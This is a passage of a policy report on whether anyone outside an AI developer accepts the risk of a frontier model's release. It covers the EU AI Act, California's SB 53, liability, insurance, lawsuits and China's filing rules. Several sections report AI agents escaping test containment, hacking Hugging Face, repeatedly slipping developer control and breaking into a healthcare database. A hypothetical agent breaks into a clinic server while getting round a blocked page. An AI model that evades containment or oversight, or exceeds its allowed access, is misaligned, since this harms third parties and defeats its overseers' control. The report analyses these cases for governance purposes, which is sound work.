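The rule on real-world testing is also evidence against treating the Commission's inaction as acceptance of a release. EU legislators made 30 days of silence count as approval when a company asks to test a high-risk system, so they knew how to write such a rule, but they wrote none for GPAI models. The better reading is therefore that providers accept the risk themselves and the Commission supervises them afterwards. The Commission becomes politically responsible for inaction once it knows about a particular danger,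 but that doesn't mean it has accepted the risk of every release it leaves alone.

The Commission could come much closer to accepting a systemic risk if a provider offers commitments to reduce it during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can make those commitments binding by a formal decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". It would then have considered a known risk in a particular model, settled on conditions and put its decision in writing. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks the commitments or gave misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly.

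Such a decision would normally come after release, so it would cover only people's continued exposure. It might also address one risk and leave the others to the company. It would still be better evidence of outside acceptance than the model's place on the Commission's list or the company's signature on the Code, so it is worth looking for when investigating a model on the European market.

### The five questions applied to the AI Act

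| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Partly | An urgent order can keep a model off the EU market, but only if the provider appears to have infringed the Act |
| Statement | Mostly, for signatories | The Model Report explains why the company finds the risk acceptable, but may arrive at launch or shortly afterwards |
| Decision | No | The provider can launch without an answer from the Commission |
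| Answerability | No | The Commission answers for how it enforces the Act, and the provider answers for the release |
| Voice | No | People at risk have no say before launch |

Under the Act, after a GPAI model reaches the market, businesses that build products on it can complain to the European Commission that its provider has broken the rules. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. These businesses may notice a fault early because they work with the model every day, but they also depend on its provider, which could make them hesitate to report it.

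Members of the public have a less direct route. Anyone who believes a company has infringed the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which may then ask the Commission to use its powers over GPAI models. A hospital patient in Lyon could file such a complaint after an attack on the hospital's computers. Before the model's launch, the patient would probably not know that a Model Report existed, and would have no right to read it or to object.

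## What California's SB 53 and similar state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain accidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. SB 53 gives California officials no power to stop or reverse a release, whereas the European Commission can ask a company to recall a model.

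### Which developers and risks the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training computation exceeds 10^26 operations, according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The count includes fine-tuning and other later changes, so an older model can cross the threshold if a company continues to train it.

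A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties concerning risk apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue must publish basic facts about a very capable model, such as its intended uses, but not an assessment of its dangers.

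The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
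- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information already available in much the same form from other public sources. The harm must also come from a "single incident." If a model committed thousands of separate thefts worth $2 billion in total, no single theft would reach the threshold.

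### What a developer must do

A large frontier developer has four main duties under SB 53.

1. **Publish a safety framework.** The company must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
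2. **Publish a transparency report.** This is due before or at the same time as the company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card with this information is enough.
3. **Report on internal use.** The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing.
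4. **Report critical safety incidents.** The Office of Emergency Services must receive a report within 15 days of the company discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 never gives an official the opportunity to refuse a release. It requires a company's framework to cover risk thresholds, but the company chooses them and no official has to approve the framework. The transparency report goes on the company's website, where state officials can read it when the public does. The Office of Emergency Services receives the internal-use summaries directly, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a company to stop using a model. The incident reports describe events that have already happened.

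The company may also remove passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the removals as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A large frontier developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt, even if it turns out to be wrong. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

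The attorney general might not discover a breach unless an employee reports it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

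SB 53's whistleblower protection is strong but covers few employees. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a danger doesn't qualify and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

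### A dangerous release that follows the law

Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, would not have to follow SB 53 for the model in the EU example, because 3 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold. If it trained a successor with 2 × 10^26 operations, its annual revenue of €2 billion would make it a large frontier developer.

Larkfield publishes its transparency report at nine in the morning. The report states that the model could help someone make a pathogen capable of killing thousands of people, and that the filter still misses 1 in 200 dangerous requests, or about 50 a month. Larkfield puts the model on sale at noon, as its own framework allows.

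Larkfield has complied with SB 53. The attorney general can read the report that afternoon and be horrified by it, but would have a claim under the act only if the facts were different.

| Change to the facts | What the state can do under SB 53 | Earliest time | Cost to Larkfield under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Read the report | Day of release | Nothing |
| The framework required a miss rate below 1 in 500 | The attorney general can sue for breach of the framework | After release | Up to $1 million |
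| Larkfield relaxed that limit just before release | Check that it publishes the new framework and a justification | Up to 30 days after the change | Nothing, if it publishes on time |
| The report knowingly gave the miss rate as 1 in 2,000 | The attorney general can sue for a false statement | After someone discovers the truth | Up to $1 million |
| An attacker uses the model to kill 60 people | The Office of Emergency Services reviews Larkfield's incident report | Up to 15 days after Larkfield discovers the incident | Nothing, if it reports on time |

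A million dollars is about four hours' revenue for Larkfield. The EU's maximum fine for the company was €60 million. The attorney general might allege several violations, and the act doesn't define how to count them, but each would require a breach of a duty, and honestly describing a terrible risk doesn't breach one.

The third row of the table shows a further weakness. A company that finds its own limit inconvenient can relax it and release the model the same day, and the public may not learn why until a month later. The published justification might embarrass Larkfield, which is sometimes effective, but people would already be using the model by then.

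Under other laws, the attorney general might ask a court to treat the release as a public nuisance, and victims could sue for damages. Both routes depend on general legal duties, and a court would have to decide how those duties apply to an AI model.

### SB 1047 and the turn from prohibition to disclosure

Both chambers of California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

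Larkfield's frank report is proof under SB 53 that the company did its duty. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have used it as evidence against the company, arguing that 50 successful requests a month for help with a deadly pathogen was an unreasonable risk.

Even so, SB 1047 would not have created an external acceptor. The developer would have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable, and no official would have had to agree before launch. The bill did provide for a board, but according to the digest on the legislative database LegiPlex, its role was to approve regulations, not individual models. Of the five questions, the bill would have improved the answer on Power by giving the state a legal ground for objecting to a release, but it would have left the answer on Decision unchanged.

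Newsom thought the bill too restrictive, according to *California takes another crack at regulating AI* (2025). He then asked a group of academic experts for advice. Their *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, intended to reduce material risks while leaving room for innovation. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener drew on the experts' recommendations to rewrite SB 53 as a transparency bill, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

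The change from banning unreasonable risk to requiring disclosure had a principled reason. A ban requires someone to decide which risks are unreasonable, and in 2024 neither regulators nor companies had an agreed way to measure the risk of a frontier model. A state can require disclosure without such a measure, and disclosure commits the state to less if early ideas about the danger turn out to be wrong.

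Politics also mattered. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened over SB 1047, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough" (quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). It is hard to say how much of the retreat came from caution about the evidence and how much from political pressure, since both favored weaker requirements.

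### The first year

Developers have published frameworks and system cards, so the most visible part of SB 53 is working. The confidential part is harder to judge because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The first annual summary of incidents, with companies' names removed, isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported.

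The best-known incident of the year fell outside the reporting rules. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, the state concluded that the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported. The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
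- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. The fourth event comes closest to covering the attack, because the model bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. But it also requires that the model deceive the developer and that the risk of catastrophe be materially higher, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

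In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. But that bill's ban on release probably wouldn't have prevented the hack, because the models were still in testing. Its requirements for testing, audits and a working shutdown mechanism might have helped more.

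California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2 October). He sued the company in mid-November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about it.

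The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its front page, but not SB 53. Yet two of its allegations closely resemble breaches of SB 53: that OpenAI's safety statements were misleading and that the company didn't follow its own internal policies. SB 53 may still play a part in the case, because unfair competition law can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. But the older laws let Attorney General Bonta seek a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't.

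The complaint also shows how little the state had learned through routine reporting. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI may dispute this account in court. If it is accurate, even an investigator with a subpoena struggled to get the facts an official would need before accepting a risk.

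### Does disclosure prepare the way for an approver?

The fullest defence of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, a few days before the lawsuit. The report starts from an "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for certainty, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence while the state decides what to do next.

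The argument supports an external approving authority in the long run. An official who had to approve Larkfield's model would want to know what miss rates other companies tolerate, how well filters that passed their tests later performed, and how often models behave in ways their developers didn't predict. Published frameworks and risk summaries can provide the miss rates, and incident reports should help with the other two. The Office of Emergency Services would also gain staff who have spent years reading such documents, and few governments have many people with that experience.

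Singer and colleagues don't treat SB 53 as sufficient. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure that serious incidents are reported to it, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also point to decisions that officials still have to make well, such as how much detail a framework must contain and which incident reports to prioritize. They expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they "allow models to be deployed", but SB 53 doesn't require developers to get California's approval before deployment.

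One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, both companies the report discusses. Another writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services. The authors disclose these moves, and their recommendations would mostly add to companies' obligations, so the moves aren't a reason to dismiss their argument.

One paper says that SB 53's approach empowers government bodies to check what companies claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in 2025 that the act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves the state to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The act's text supports this objection. It lets officials receive and review reports, but it doesn't require an outside audit or give the Office of Emergency Services a right to inspect a model. California has since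 passed SB 813, which sets up a scheme for certifying private auditors, but Moses notes that developers don't have to use one.

SB 53's definition of an incident also excludes most smaller accidents and near misses, which is the evidence a future approver would most need. Catastrophes are rare, so people learn how complex systems fail mainly from these lesser events. A record of more than 80 losses of control would help anyone estimate how often containment fails, but these came to light through an investigation into one company. Widening the definition would make the case for disclosure considerably stronger, and would be much easier than creating a licensing office.

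### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which Singer and colleagues describe as frameworks inspired by SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the conservative think tank AEI, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

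As described, neither law appears to let anyone outside the developer refuse a release. Three states could therefore receive documents about the same model without any of them having to approve its release. The extra laws may still help, because a company that misleads the public could face action from officials in more than one state.

### Federal preemption

SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. In June 2025, while California was still drafting the bill, Congress was considering a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to GovTech's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*. Congress dropped the moratorium, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

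Moses reported in November 2026 that a Justice Department task force on AI litigation was targeting California's laws, among others. The task force can ask courts to strike down a state law but can't repeal one itself. SB 53 was still in force that month, and California was preparing to extend it. The task force would have more reason to challenge a stricter law that required approval before release, because such a law could keep a model from customers across the country.

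SB 53 also defers to the federal government in two narrower ways. The Office of Emergency Services may let companies meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company that tested a model for the government under a contract requiring secrecy might argue that it couldn't publish some of the findings in California.

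These state laws don't appear to create an external authority that approves releases, so Congress would not eliminate one by displacing them. The public would, however, lose the frameworks, reports and incident records unless a federal law also required them.

### The five questions applied to SB 53

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power | No | No official can forbid a release under the act |
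| Statement | Partly | The company publishes a summary of its risk assessment by launch, but may redact it and needn't justify the remaining risk |
| Decision | No | The company can release the model as soon as it publishes its report |
| Answerability | No | The attorney general answers for enforcing the act, and the company for the release |
| Voice | No | Members of the public can report a critical safety incident, but only after it has happened |

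California may change some of these requirements. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which asked for advice on placing independent verifiers inside AI laboratories, having them check companies' safety filings, requiring a "kill switch" and widening the definition of a critical safety incident. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

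The resulting recommendations would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026). Under these recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

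A shutdown order would normally come too late to give an outside body the power to approve a release. The verification requirement could give a verifier that power if developers had to keep a model off the market until the verifier found that it met the state's standards.

The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A bill passed in 2027 without that vote would apply from January 2028. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

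## Who bears the loss when no outsider has accepted the risk

If a released model harms someone and nobody outside the company accepted the risk, the injured person can sue the company, which can't defend itself by saying the government approved the design. But the injured person may struggle to prove what caused the harm, and the company's insurance may cover only a small part of a large loss.

### The government contractor defence

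A military contractor can sometimes escape liability for a dangerous design because the government approved it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure had held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

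By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The court reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against other aims, and that juries shouldn't second-guess the government's choice by making the contractor pay for it. The third condition is there because a contractor might otherwise gain by hiding a hazard. The dissenting justices objected that Congress had considered giving contractors this protection but had never done so.

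The records behind an official's signature accepting a hazard can help a contractor show what the government approved and what it knew, but the signature doesn't automatically establish this defence.

The defence can leave the victim with the loss. Since 1950 the courts have generally barred US service members from suing the government for injuries connected with their service, so a family that loses its case against the contractor may receive only military benefits. When an outside body accepts the risk, it is clear who made the decision, but there is no guarantee that anyone will compensate the people harmed.

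### Why testing doesn't protect an AI developer

Voluntary testing of a commercial model doesn't come close to meeting the conditions in *Boyle*.

| Condition | Commercial model tested by CAISI |
|---|---|
| Government approved precise specifications | No. The developer designs the model, and CAISI approves nothing |
| Product conformed to them | There are no approved specifications to compare it with |
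| Supplier warned of known dangers | Perhaps, if the developer told CAISI everything it knew |

Even selling a model to the government might not protect its developer from liability. The court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no particular interest in how their hatches open, so the manufacturer gets no protection. An agency that buys access to a ready-made chatbot is much like that official.

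The commerce secretary used the word "approve" when he lifted the export controls on Fable 5, but that probably wouldn't help Anthropic either, because he wasn't approving a design.

Testing can make a developer's legal position worse. If an institute reports a way around a filter and the developer releases the model anyway, a victim's lawyer can use the report to show that the developer knew about the weakness. But a developer that fixed the weakness can use the same report as evidence of care.

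Some proposals would give developers more protection. The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. No official would have to approve the models.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) suggests a federal qualification framework modelled on the SAFETY Act of 2002. Under that act, the Department of Homeland Security reviews anti-terrorism technology. Its certification gives the seller a presumption that the government contractor defence applies to claims arising from a terrorist attack. A close copy for AI would give developers something like the protection in *Boyle*, but only after an official had examined and approved the product. CSIS is a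 think tank, and its proposal would need action by Congress to take effect.

### How the law divides a loss today

Contracts are the first thing that determines how their parties divide a loss, but liability caps and indemnities do not bind anyone who never signed. AI vendors cap what they will pay their customers, and CSIS finds that these caps push the remaining risk onto the businesses that use the models, and from them to consumers. By contrast, Anthropic's share prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a ceiling, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

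In the United States, a third party harmed by a frontier model would probably claim negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury by that failure. The standard of reasonable care for releasing a frontier model is unsettled, so a court might look at the developer's own safety policy and at what its competitors do. The comparison with competitors helps the developer if the whole industry runs the same risk.

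Product liability can be easier for the victim because it focuses more on the defect than on the company's conduct. American courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after a teenager's death, but that early ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software and AI. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant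 shows that the defect or link is likely. A company can't exclude this liability by contract.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could be important for a model whose abilities surprise its own developer.

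When someone deliberately misuses a model, the victim will probably find causation hardest to prove. Suppose a person falls ill from a pathogen that an attacker made with help from Larkfield's model. The victim would have to find out that the attacker used the model and show that the attacker would have failed without it. Larkfield holds the chat logs, and if it had published the model's weights, there might be no logs. Larkfield could also argue that the attacker is to blame for choosing to commit a crime.

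### A patient who never used the model

An accident with an AI agent is easier to trace. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits, alleges that agents acting without human control gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. Those affected hadn't chosen to use the models.

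Suppose a travel company pays Larkfield $30,000 a year for an agent that collects hotel prices. While looking for a way round a blocked page, the agent breaks into a server that also holds a clinic's records and overwrites some prescriptions. A patient, Ms Ortiz, receives ten times her usual dose and spends a month in hospital. Her losses come to $400,000.

She sues all three organisations, and a jury finds each of them partly at fault.

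| Defendant | Share of fault | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Travel company, which didn't supervise the agent | 50% | $200,000 |
| Clinic, which had no check on altered records | 30% | $120,000 |
| Larkfield, which released an agent prone to such behaviour | 20% | $80,000 |

The travel company has gone bankrupt, and its insurance excludes AI. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, Ms Ortiz collects $200,000 and bears the other half of the loss. In a state that lets her recover the full amount from any defendant at fault, Larkfield or the clinic may have to cover the travel company's share.

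If the travel company were solvent, it would pay its $200,000 and might then try to recover some of it from Larkfield. If their contract capped Larkfield's liability at one year's fees, or $30,000, the travel company would still bear at least $170,000 for the behaviour of a model it didn't build.

In Lyon, Ms Ortiz could rely on the new directive if the model reached the European market after 9 December. She wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and Larkfield couldn't reduce what it owed her by blaming the travel company. She would still have to convince the court that the model was defective.

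### What insurers have done

Ordinary business insurance policies mostly predate generative AI and, according to CSIS, are generally understood to cover it. But more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Approval allows insurers to use an exclusion but doesn't require them to, so the number of businesses that lose cover won't be clear until the next round of renewals.

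A smaller market is developing for insurance that does cover AI. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI. Such products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Insurers have reasons to be cautious. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that generative AI fails three standard tests of insurability: the largest possible loss is too big, there is too little history to estimate how often losses happen, and insurers can't see how customers use the technology. Insurers also normally depend on most customers not suffering major losses at the same time, but many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands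 of claims at once.

Developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in coverage, which would pay for less than a third of the $1 billion incident its own framework describes. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Semafor reported in October 2025 that some of the money would come from the company's own funds.

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that after a catastrophe, one insurer or even the whole industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning shows that Anthropic doesn't assume insurance would fully compensate everyone harmed. It isn't a forecast, because companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

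### Does pricing a risk amount to accepting it?

An insurer accepts the risk of a financial loss, up to a limit, in return for a premium. It asks for information before deciding whether to provide cover, and it pays if it is wrong. In those respects it resembles an external acceptor of risk more closely than a testing institute does.

An insurer usually can't stop a release, because the developer can go ahead without cover. The insurer also has no reason to care about harm above the policy limit. If a policy pays up to $50 million, an accident that kills 50 people and one that kills 50,000 could cost the insurer the same.

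Insurers can block an activity when others require insurance for it. CSIS describes how the United States and its European allies cut Iran's oil exports in 2012 by denying tankers liability insurance, which worked because nearly all major oil ports refuse uninsured ships. A law requiring frontier developers to carry insurance before releasing models would give insurers similar power to block releases. They might use it well, as fire insurers did when they helped create building codes. CSIS acknowledges that it is uncomfortable to leave public safety to companies that need only consider their own losses.

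Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer pays for part of its mistakes. An employee of the AI insurance start-up AIUC, writing for LawAI, asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely use legal manoeuvres to shield their customers from liability. That probably depends on whether insurers can inspect the models, which most can't yet do.

### The suit of 12 November 2026

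Some campaigners want the courts to act before a loss occurs. On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and barring AI systems from directing research into such systems by themselves, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

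The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, as the attorney general's case against OpenAI does. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two are letting AI systems improve themselves and building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

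A private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue under this law. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

The plaintiffs' evidence supports a narrower order better than a general freeze. The 2026 hacks had identifiable victims, and a judge could order a company to contain its tests properly. For the larger danger, the complaint relies on executives' statements, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such remarks are alarming, and awkward for the companies, but a judge can't determine from them which model would cause the harm or how much risk is too much. California judges can also decline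 unfair-competition cases that would require them to settle complex economic policy.

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit and the other companies didn't immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had filed a response by 13 November. On 18 November, Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) mentioned no ruling.

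Florida has asked for something closer to an approving authority. It sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

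If a judge granted any of these orders, someone outside the company would have refused a risk before the public was exposed to it. Denying an order wouldn't necessarily mean the judge had accepted the risk, because the judge might find that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, or hadn't proved their case, without forming a view on whether the risk was tolerable. Courts also act only when someone brings a claim, so most releases would never come before a judge.

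### Is the threat of liability enough?

Supporters of liability argue that a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. No regulator has to guess in advance which safeguards will work. Liability also covers dangers that nobody thought to put in a rule.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 when this argument holds. Liability has the advantage when private parties know more about the risks than regulators do, and when it has lower administrative costs. Regulation has the advantage when whoever causes the harm might be unable to pay for it or might never be sued. Frontier AI has all of these features. Liability could work fairly well for everyday accidents like the one at Ms Ortiz's clinic, provided that victims can find out what happened. A catastrophe is different because the damages could exceed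 what a company can pay.

Suppose Larkfield is worth $20 billion, and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but Larkfield can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $20 million. If a safeguard that removed the danger cost $100 million, the public would want Larkfield to buy it, but liability alone would give the company no financial reason to.

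The largest developers are worth far more than Larkfield, so they have more to lose. However, compensation can't bring back the dead, and much of a developer's value comes from investors' hope of future profit, which would disappear in the disaster just when victims needed the money.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company had run. This would make the company pay while it still could. But the proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first, and on a jury estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than carelessness.

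CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under that act, nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, up to a legal cap on their total liability. But an American nuclear operator also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it can run a reactor. CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI companies' risk controls, which would give insurers better information. If Congress adopted the backstop without any power to refuse a release, taxpayers could have to pay for a catastrophe whose risk only the developer had accepted.

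## What a real approving authority would need

American law doesn't let a company run a reactor, sell a new drug or deliver a new type of airliner until a government agency has agreed. China requires a decision from officials before a company offers a chatbot to the public. No country has a comparable system for the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, but these systems show what an approving authority could do and how it could fail.

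### China's filing system

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers most general chatbots. Provincial officials examine the documents and test the model before the national office decides. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

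A technical document of February 2024 sets out the grounds, listing 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

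Catastrophic risk is only a small part of this. The document tells providers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or help make biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for them. The rules also exempt research and internal use when no service is offered to the public.

The Chinese regulator therefore meets the Power and Decision criteria, but the risk it accepts is mostly that a chatbot will say something the state dislikes. Its record is good evidence that officials can decide on hundreds of AI services, and a warning that a government may use this power to censor.

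### Drug approval

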